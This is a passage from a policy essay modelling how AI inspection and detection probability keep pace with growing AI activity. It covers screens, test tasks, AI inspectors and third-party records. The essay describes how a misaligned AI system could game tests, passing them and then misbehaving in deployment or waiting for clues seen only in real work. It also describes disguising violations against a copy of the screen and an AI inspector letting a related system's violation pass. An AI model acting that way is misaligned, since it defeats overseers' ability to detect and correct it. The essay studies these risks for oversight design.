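| 90% | 1% | 20,909 | 7.7% |
| 100% | 1% | 21,101 | 8.5% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 11,318 | 14.3% |
| 90% | 5% | 97,632 | 1.7% |
| 72.8% | 5.9% | 114,564 | 1.1% |

Halving the false alarms nearly doubles p, while eliminating every miss adds less than one percentage point to it. The last row uses the error rates of the cheaper language-model audit of agent records described earlier. With those rates, the gain would be 12-fold instead of 83-fold.

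Even that may be too optimistic, because those rates apply to single runs. If a deployment completes 1,000 runs a year and the screen wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, almost every clean deployment will have at least one flag. To flag only 1% of clean deployments, the screen would have to wrongly flag no more than about one clean run in 100,000.

### How long the gain lasts

The number of flags grows with activity. Doubling activity each year has the following effect if the share of violating deployments and the screen's error rates stay the same.

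| Year | Deployments | Flags | p without the screen | p with the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 653 | 3% | 54% |
| 2 | 240,000 | 2,614 | 0.75% | 54% |
| 5 | 1.92 million | 20,909 | 0.09% | 7.7% |
| 8 | 15.4 million | 167,270 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 61.4 million | 669,082 | 0.003% | 0.24% |

At first, inspectors can examine every flagged deployment, so p stays at 54%. After about 2.2 years, flags outnumber inspections, and p then halves every year, as it does without the screen. An 83-fold gain equals about 6.4 doublings, so p falls back to 3% after 6.4 years. With a penalty ratio of 100, the break-even point moves from 1.6 years to about 8 years.

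As with the IAEA's reforms, a gain of m delays the decline by ln(m) / (g − c) years. With a growth gap of 0.05 instead of yearly doubling, the same screen would delay the decline by 88 years. A screen like this could therefore solve the problem for practical purposes if activity grew slowly.

### When violators learn to look ordinary

The 90% figure assumes that violators do nothing to avoid the screen. If they learn what it looks for, p after five years changes as follows.

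| Violations flagged | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 0.93% |
| 1% | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 0.009% |

If the screen flags violators only as often as everyone else, 1% of the time, the gain disappears. If violators look more ordinary than honest operators, inspectors would do better to choose at random. An AI system may be good at making its records look ordinary, especially if it can get a copy of the screen and test them against it.

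But fraudsters may have to give up much of their gain to look ordinary. If a fraud has to shrink to a tenth of its size to avoid notice, the screen has prevented most of the harm without catching anyone.

An inspectorate can measure what its screen misses by reserving some inspections for deployments chosen at random. If it reserves 600 of the 3,000, p for violators the screen can detect falls by about a fifth, to 6.2%. Violators the screen cannot detect face a p of only 0.02%, which deters almost nobody. But if hidden violations spread to 1% of deployments, the 600 inspections would have a 97% chance of finding at least one. They would also supply new examples for the screen, which would otherwise be updated only with the kinds of violation it already flags.

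### When more monitoring only creates more work

Violators can also adapt after inspectors catch them. Jin and colleagues model a firm that can respond to a capped penalty by redesigning its harmful practice, so that the regulator has to detect it again. Depending on how good detection is, the firm complies from the start, violates until the regulator recognises the practice, or keeps redesigning it indefinitely.

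As a simplified example, suppose a harmful practice earns $100,000 a month, the penalty is $300,000 and a redesign costs $200,000. If the regulator takes less than three months to detect the practice, the firm loses money by starting it. If detection takes between three and five months, the firm starts the practice but doesn't redesign it after being caught, because the next version would earn less than the $500,000 combined cost of the redesign and another penalty. If detection takes longer than five months, the firm redesigns the practice each time it is caught.

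If better AI monitoring cuts detection from twelve months to six, the regulator handles twice as many cases, but the firm never stops the practice, so the harm stays the same. Detection would have to take less than five months to reduce the harm, or less than three and a half if the firm also uses AI and its redesign cost falls to $50,000. Jin and colleagues find the same kind of threshold in their model, so a modest investment in AI monitoring can add to the workload without reducing harm.

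Jin and colleagues also find that when people must review every flag and have little time, the screen's precision, especially its false positive rate, matters as much as how intensively it detects. Precision matters more in the running example, because clean deployments outnumber violating ones by about a thousand to one.

### The surge in AI-found software flaws

Software security in 2026 showed what can happen when AI makes searching for flaws much easier but people still have to check the findings and make the fixes. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software. Six outside security firms check some of the findings, and the software's maintainers have to fix the flaws. The figures below, from Anthropic (2026), are for 2 November.

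| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by Claude as possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by outside firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Anthropic calls human checking "the rate limiting step". It sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

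Fixes have grown faster than reports. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted figures showing that maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws by 22 May. The share fixed has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unfixed flaws has tripled from about 1,500 to 4,460.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is bleaker, counting 11,813 new findings between early September and early November but only 15 new fixes. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only the 217 flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the figure of 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released. The larger figure is probably the better measure. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

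The number of false alarms is uncertain because the outside firms checked only 17% of the findings. They confirmed 94.2% of those. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, analysed 34 reports from the project and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). His sample is small and covers only one program, and a maintainer may not regard a genuine bug as a security problem. Still, an inspectorate should not assume that the error rate on checked flags also applies to unchecked ones.

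Organisations with enough engineers can keep up. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. But some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, because a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to fix.

The US National Vulnerability Database came under the same pressure. Its analysts, who work at the standards agency NIST, add details such as severity to reports of new flaws. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. The analysts processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the backlog kept growing. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw (NIST, 2026).

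NIST's analysts now prioritize flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and flaws in critical software or software the federal government uses, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). The other flaws stay in the database, and users can email NIST to request an analysis. NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some serious flaws. Its announcement doesn't mention checking a random sample of the rest, which would show how often this happens.

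Forecasters underestimated the growth in new software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports two forecasts for the year, of about 50,000 and 70,000, but VulnCheck had already counted 93,450 by 9 November. At their 2025 pace, NIST's analysts could have processed fewer than half that number.

NIST also stopped routinely assigning its own severity scores and now relies on those from submitters. This saves time but makes the database more dependent on the quality of submissions. The security company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of 55 flaws from one source. All of them had reached the database, one with the maximum severity score (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*). By August, NIST was asking the public how to modernise the database for AI-powered research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST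 Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

Rationing is reasonable when most findings matter little. Attackers exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck traced to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026, about the usual rate (Joos 2026, *AI finds plenty of security flaws*). But waiting for known exploitation means acting only after an attack. An AI inspectorate would also face a harder problem than NIST does, because software flaws are mostly accidents and do not change to avoid detection.

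### Tests that look like real work

Developers can also catch misconduct without inspecting real deployments by giving an AI system test tasks that it cannot tell from real ones. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, models a developer who cannot punish an AI system that may be misaligned, but can decide whether to deploy it. A misaligned system gains R if it misbehaves in real work, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets nothing if the developer doesn't deploy it.

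If the system knows which tasks are tests, it will pass them all and misbehave afterwards. So the developer erases its memory after each test and makes the tests look like the real task. The system then has to behave well with the same probability, γ, every time. If the developer deploys it only after it passes N tests, its expected payoff is

γ^N × ((1 − γ) × R − γ)

The first factor is the chance of passing every test and the second is what it can expect from deployment. The system does best by choosing

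γ = N / (N + 1) × R / (R + 1)

Suppose R is 9, so the system wants to misbehave nine times as much as it dislikes behaving well.

| Tests | Behaves well in each task | Passes every test | Passes every test, then misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

More tests make the system behave better and make it more likely to reveal itself. The paper shows that a developer can make the system behave perfectly if it would rather behave well than lose its deployment.

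Screening works in this model even if the developer cannot commit to a testing policy in advance. But if the system keeps its memory and the developer only randomises the number of tests, screening fails without that commitment, because the system can recognise when no more tests are coming.

The same idea can deter violations during deployment. If a system meets one test opportunity to violate for every ten real ones and cannot tell them apart, each violation has a 1 in 11 (9.1%) chance of being detected. This chance doesn't fall as activity grows, provided the developer can keep generating one test for every ten real opportunities. Confirming a failed test should also take much less than 50 hours, because the designers already know what a violation would look like.

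This works only to the extent that the system can't tell tests from real work. If it recognises 90% of the tests, its chance of detection drops from 9.1% to about 1%. In the Global Priorities Institute model, screening still works when the system has imperfect clues about whether it is being tested, as long as every clue it might see in real work also appears in some tests. If even one clue appears only in real work, such as confirmation that a bank has moved real money, a system could behave well until it sees that clue.

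Tests also cover only what an AI system decides for itself. They do not deter human operators, who know which customers are real, and they catch only the kinds of violation that designers think to include. A plan that unfolds over several years would be hard to simulate. Developers should keep some kinds of test out of training so that systems do not learn to recognise them.

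## Making inspection capacity grow with activity

An automated screen or a faster inspection raises the detection probability once, and growth then wears the gain away. For p to stop falling, the growth gap itself has to close. Let U be the number of deployments in the unmeasured region, which in the running example has so far meant all of them. Then

p = inspections per year × q / U

If q stays the same, p holds steady only when inspections grow as fast as U. An inspectorate can carry out more inspections by hiring people or using AI inspectors. A government can slow the growth of U by having more AI activity reliably recorded, or by limiting how much AI activity may run uninspected.

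### Hiring inspectors in proportion

Keeping the audit rate at 5% while deployments double every year takes 3,200 inspectors after five years and about 102,000 after ten. A levy on each deployment could pay for them. Suppose an inspector costs $200,000 a year, including training and equipment. The first 100 inspectors then cost $20 million, or $333 per deployment. Five years later the bill is $640 million, which is still $333 for each of the 1.92 million deployments. In general,

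p = (levy / yearly cost of an inspector) × inspections per inspector × q

The number of deployments no longer appears in the formula. With 30 inspections per inspector and a q of 0.6, p stays at 3% as long as the levy rises as fast as the cost of an inspector and there are enough people to hire.

Operators would probably not pay for this voluntarily. Catalini and colleagues treat checking as a public good, because each firm pays the full cost of its own checks but the resulting tools and precedents help everyone. In their model, a firm that bears only a tenth of the harm it might cause stops adding checks once the next one costs more than a tenth of its value to society. A compulsory levy would fund checking without relying on firms to volunteer.

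Finding the people is harder than raising the money. After 20 years of doubling, the inspectorate would need 105 million inspectors, more than half the American labour force. Long before that, it would be short of experienced staff, because an organisation that doubles every year always has half its people in their first year. If first-year inspectors complete half as many inspections as their colleagues, p drops to 2.25% and stays there.

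Skilled inspectors may also become more expensive. Catalini and colleagues assume that experts' wages rise faster than their experience. If doubling an expert's experience multiplies the wage by 2.8 but only halves the time a check takes, each check costs about 40% more. Meanwhile, AI services may get cheaper. If a deployment earns $50,000 a year, the levy takes 0.7% of its revenue. If inspectors' costs then rise by 10% a year and revenue per deployment falls by 20% a year, the levy would take 3.3% after five years and 16% after ten, though operators would lobby hard against it well before it reached 16%.

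Governments don't always keep up even when they have the money. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 directed $80 billion to the IRS, partly to hire auditors. By January 2026, the agency's audit and collection staff had fallen to 17,517, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. There are fewer of the revenue agents who handle the most complicated returns than at any time since the 1950s, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. A levy that went straight to the inspectorate, without a yearly vote on its budget, would be somewhat safer, but a later government could still repeal it.

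Hiring inspectors in proportion to activity is the obvious answer when activity grows by 5% or 10% a year. It might also work for a few years if activity doubled every year, but after that the additional inspections would have to come from something other than hiring.

### Letting AI systems do the inspecting

Suppose AI inspectors examine every deployment and, like the human inspectors in the running example, find 60% of the violations in the deployments they examine. Then p is 60%, and a penalty worth two-thirds of the gain is enough to deter violations. If inspecting a deployment takes 1% of the computing power the deployment uses, inspection stays at 1% of deployments' total computing power as activity grows. So p stops falling as long as operators pay for that 1% and the AI inspectors don't get worse at recognising violations.

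People would then spend their hours checking the AI inspectors. If they recheck n verdicts chosen at random and find that a share e of them are wrong, the 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √(e × (1 − e) / n)

With 3,000 rechecks and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is 1.1 percentage points, and it is practically the same for 60,000 deployments as for 61 million. The best argument for a fixed human budget is that people can measure how good the AI inspectors are without enlarging the sample as deployments grow.

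But measuring errors doesn't correct them. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies how to correct them with as little human effort as possible. An AI system makes a series of decisions and attaches a confidence score to each. An auditor reviews some of them and corrects every mistake among those, aiming to keep the share of final decisions that are wrong below a target. Suppose the AI inspectors are wrong 10% of the time and the target is 5%. Even if the confidence scores led people only to wrong verdicts, people would still have to correct 5% of all verdicts. That is 3,000 a year at the start, which is the inspectorate's whole capacity. After five doublings it is 96,000, which takes 3,200 inspectors, so the inspectorate is back to hiring in proportion to activity.

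People can, however, correct many verdicts at once. If a recheck shows that the AI inspectors miss a certain kind of false invoice, their developers can retrain them and rerun them on the stored records of every deployment, correcting thousands of verdicts with a few dozen hours of human work. This works for errors that share a cause people have identified.

Serious violations are also much rarer than one in ten, which makes the sample less informative. Suppose 0.1% of deployments contain a violation and people recheck 3,000 that the AI inspectors have passed. The rechecks would find no violations in 17% of years if the AI inspectors caught nothing, and in 49% of years if they caught 60% of violations. A year in which the rechecks find nothing is therefore only weak evidence that the AI inspectors work. If there are only 60 violations among 1.92 million deployments, the rechecks find nothing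 in 95% of years when the AI inspectors catch nothing and in 98% when they catch 60%. Planted violations are more informative. If the inspectorate plants 400 and the AI inspectors catch 60% of them, the margin of error on that rate is about five percentage points, whatever the number of real deployments.

The estimate of how many violations AI inspectors catch also depends on which verdicts people recheck. Agarwal and colleagues propose that a judge, who may be a person, review every answer that an AI auditor flags and a random share of the rest. They warn that the reviewed answers are not a representative sample. Suppose AI inspectors flag 1,000 deployments and pass 59,000. People recheck all of the flagged deployments, confirming 600 violations, and a random 1% of the passed ones, finding three more. Those three represent about 300 violations among all the passed deployments, so the AI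 inspectors caught about 600 of 900, or two-thirds. Someone who counted only the rechecked deployments would wrongly conclude that the AI inspectors caught 600 of 603.

Operators may also dispute verdicts. After five doublings, AI inspectors that find 60% of violations and wrongly condemn 0.1% of compliant deployments would issue about 3,070 adverse findings a year, most of them mistaken. If every operator appealed and each appeal took a 50-hour human inspection, appeals would use up the entire budget. The human budget can therefore stay fixed only if people can settle appeals quickly. The inspectorate could require each finding to come with evidence that a person can check in an hour, such as two records that contradict each other. Catalini and colleagues call this easy verification and give the example of mathematical proofs, which can be much easier to check than to discover. One-hour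 appeals would fit within the budget for more than five further doublings, but they would not catch the violations that AI inspectors miss.

### Do AI inspectors share blind spots?

Catalini and colleagues object that using AI to check AI creates false confidence. In their model, cheap AI checking makes more tasks look affordable to verify, so the share of work counted as verified holds up. If the checker fails in the same ways as the system it checks, more and more bad work passes without appearing in the official figures. They assume that the two systems' failures are correlated rather than measuring the correlation, but other researchers have measured something close to it.

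*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

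Forecasting studies point the same way. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of a model trade on the answers to questions. The errors of two copies had a correlation of 0.68. By the same reasoning as for animals from one herd, b copies are worth

b / (1 + (b − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters, which is about 1.4 for ten copies and never more than 1.5, however many copies there are. The ten together were right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, so the extra nine added nothing detectable.

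*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. This probably overstates how much the models have in common. The paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so even forecasters with nothing in common would all be wrong together whenever events surprised them.

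*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more broadly that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement one expected. If two models each get 80% of questions right and their errors are independent, both will be right or both wrong on 68% of questions. If they instead miss the same 20% because those questions are too hard for either, that figure rises to 100%, without the models sharing any particular flaw.

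For an inspectorate, the cause of the agreement matters less than the result. If each of two AI inspectors misses a share m of violations and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

chance that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

| Correlation between misses | Both AI inspectors miss | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% |
| 0.68 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 35% | 65% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |

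A second inspector that shared no blind spots with the first would raise p from 60% to 84%. With the correlation found between copies of one model, the second inspector would add only eight percentage points. The right remedy depends on why the inspectors miss the same violations. If they learned the same mistakes from similar training data, an inspector trained differently would help. If the violation is too hard for any of them to detect, the inspectorate needs better evidence, such as access to bank records or hardware.

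None of these studies involved inspections, or anyone trying to hide something. The correlation could be lower when AI systems examine accounts with time and tools than when they answer exam questions. It could also be higher, because a violator can look for something that all AI inspectors overlook. An AI system built on the same model as its inspector is well placed to do this, and the inspector might deliberately let the violation pass.

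Human rechecks can reveal such failures only when people recognise the errors. Suppose AI inspectors miss 40% of violations and human inspectors would also miss three-quarters of those. Out of every 100 violations, the AI inspectors catch 60 and the rechecks can reveal only ten more. The AI inspectors therefore seem to miss 10 of the 70 known violations, or about 14%, and rechecking a larger sample would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 40%.

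A good track record may also make reviewers careless. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial figures in drafts written by another AI. Checking every line of a draft took nine lookups. When the reviewer was told that 3% of figures were wrong, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft than when it knew the true share, which was 30%. The reviewer was a single AI model, so this isn't evidence about people, but people who have read that the AI inspectors are nearly always right may well be tempted to skim.

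The inspectorate can deal with part of this by having people inspect without seeing the AI's verdict or its choice of records. It can also have outsiders plant the test violations, so that the AI inspectors' developers don't know what to expect. Kim and colleagues likewise advise checking each grading model against known correct answers, separately for every model it grades.

AI inspectors seem worth having even if most violators can fool them. After five doublings, 100 human inspectors working alone give a p of 0.09%. If nine in ten violators could fool every AI inspector and the tenth faced a p of 60%, the average would still be 6%. But the nine would face almost no risk, and they are likely to be the most capable violators. The danger Catalini and colleagues describe becomes real if a government sees that AI inspects 100% of deployments and decides it no longer needs human inspectors.

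### Getting more activity on the record

Tax authorities get most people to report their wages honestly without auditing them, because employers report the same wages. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in Denmark that randomly assigned half of more than 40,000 taxpayers to thorough audits. The auditors found hardly any evasion in income that employers, banks or other third parties had reported, but a good deal in income that only the taxpayer had reported.

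The American figures in the table, from the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), show the same pattern. Withholding means the payer sends part of the money straight to the tax authority.

| How visible the income is | Examples | Share misreported | Unpaid tax, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party reports and withholding | Wages | 1% | $9 billion |
| Third-party reports only | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% | $22 billion |
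| Little or no reporting | Sole traders, rents, farms | 55% | $179 billion |

The least visible income accounts for 47% of the tax that individuals underreport. Capital gains and partnership income, which third parties partly report, add another $71 billion.

The percentages come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, adjusted for evasion that the auditors probably missed. The dollar figures for 2022 assume that people have behaved the same way since, so they cannot show whether the recent loss of auditors has made a difference. These are still the latest estimates. Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS has delayed the update due in autumn 2025, and EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reports that it had still not appeared by mid-November 2026.

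A modest change in audit rates could not plausibly produce a gap as large as the one between 1% and 55%. Third-party reporting doesn't explain all of it, since people who run their own businesses differ from employees in other ways, and their income is harder to calculate. But the Danish letters threatening an audit mainly changed how much people declared of the income that nobody else had reported, which suggests that they had little room to cheat on the rest.

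Records of this kind also grow with activity. Each new job produces a wage report, which a computer can compare with the tax return. For AI, the equivalents might be a cloud company's record of what ran on its chips, a bank's record of payments, or a customer's confirmation that goods arrived. Customers could also do something like withholding by keeping back part of the price until the result has proved sound.

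With a fixed number of inspectors, p stays steady only if reliable records cover all of the growth. If deployments double every year, records must cover 97% of them after five years and 99.9% after ten to keep U at 60,000. Each time deployments double, the share outside the records must halve. If a reform put 90% of activity on the record and coverage then stayed at that level, p would rise tenfold for the rest, but growth would cancel that gain in 3.3 years. The last few percent are likely to be the hardest to record, because they include work whose results take years to show and work that somebody wants to keep off the record.

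Better logs could help in the unmeasured region too, by making inspections quicker. Catalini and colleagues favour tamper-evident logs, digital signatures and hardware that certifies which model ran, with which tools and with whose permission. They expect buyers to pay more for work that comes with these records, so some operators would keep them unprompted. If logs halved both the setup time and the time needed to find a violation, p would double, which would offset one year of doubling in activity.

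### When a record is worth trusting

An employer has little reason to understate an employee's wages, because it deducts them from its taxable profit. The employer and employee would also have to cooperate on a false report, and either might later reveal it. Many potential witnesses to AI activity are less independent. A cloud company earns money from the operators whose activity it would report, and it may run AI services of its own. When one company's AI agent buys from another's, both agents may be copies of the same model, in which case two matching records are little better evidence than one.

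Cryptographic records have a different weakness. A signature on an invoice can prove which model issued it and when, and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the goods existed.

Operators may also do only what a new rule measures. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model an AI vendor that chooses how open to be to audits and how much to spend on preventing harm. Buyers demand a minimum level of openness, but openness also exposes the vendor to penalties, so the vendor provides exactly the minimum. Customers who cannot easily switch to another supplier hardly monitor the vendor, because they have little use for what they would find.

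In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, harm occurs 60% of the time if the vendor does nothing. When customers are locked in and nobody else audits, the vendor reduces this to 37%. Making it easier to switch lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. They chose these numbers for illustration, so only the direction of the changes means much. Independent audits, incident reports and liability for actual harm all work in the model because the vendor doesn't control the evidence or cannot escape the cost.

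An inspectorate that relies on third-party records should therefore prefer records that an operator could falsify only with help from someone the falsification would harm. It also has to inspect, at random, some deployments whose records look perfect, because some of those records may be forged.

### Tying growth to inspection

A government could also cap the number of deployments according to its inspection capacity. If it licensed only as many as its inspectors could cover at a 5% audit rate, 100 inspectors would allow 60,000 deployments, and each additional inspector would allow another 600. In the licensed part of the economy, p would stop falling immediately, because the law would limit g to c.

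If the number of deployments would otherwise have doubled every year, a cap would result in 1.86 million fewer of them after five years. If each would have produced a net benefit of $10,000 a year, the economy would lose $18.6 billion a year, while hiring the 3,100 inspectors needed to cover those deployments would cost $620 million. A cap therefore makes little sense while qualified people are available to hire.

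If they are not, the cost of the cap should be compared with the harm that the extra deployments would do. When one deployment in 1,000 contains a hidden violation, the cap is worth its cost only if the average violation does more than $10 million of damage. If deterrence has collapsed and one in ten contains a violation, the threshold falls to $100,000. Most falsified accounts would do less than $10 million of damage, but a violation that helped an AI system escape human control would do far more. This favours limiting only the kinds of deployment that could do the worst damage.

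Exempting deployments with trustworthy third-party records could make a cap less burdensome, and would give operators a strong reason to have their activity recorded. The government could also auction the licences and spend the proceeds on training inspectors, or give an operator 600 extra licences for each qualified inspector it paid for. The inspectorate would have to assign those inspectors to other operators, so that nobody inspected the firm that paid their salary.

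Such a limit could apply at existing decision points. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors at an AI laboratory to receive alerts before large training runs, internal use and outside release, each of which already needs approval. A laboratory or a regulator could withhold approval while too much earlier work still awaited an audit.

A cap gives operators a reason to deploy without a licence. If a tenth of the 1.86 million excluded deployments went ahead anyway, there would be 186,000 illegal deployments, three times the number of legal ones. The average p across both groups would be about 0.7%, and the illegal deployments would face no random inspection. Operators would also merge deployments to use fewer licences, so the limit would have to count runs or computing power as well.

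Activity could also move abroad. Catalini and colleagues describe countries as rivals that each value their own AI capability minus some fraction of the other's. A country that slows down alone falls behind immediately, while the safety benefit is uncertain and comes later, so each prefers to keep going even if both would be better off slowing down together. Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance, which make operators pay for the risks they create. An operator that had to insure its uninspected deployments might slow down on its own, or pay for inspections to lower its premium, though insurers would need their own inspectors to set premiums correctly.
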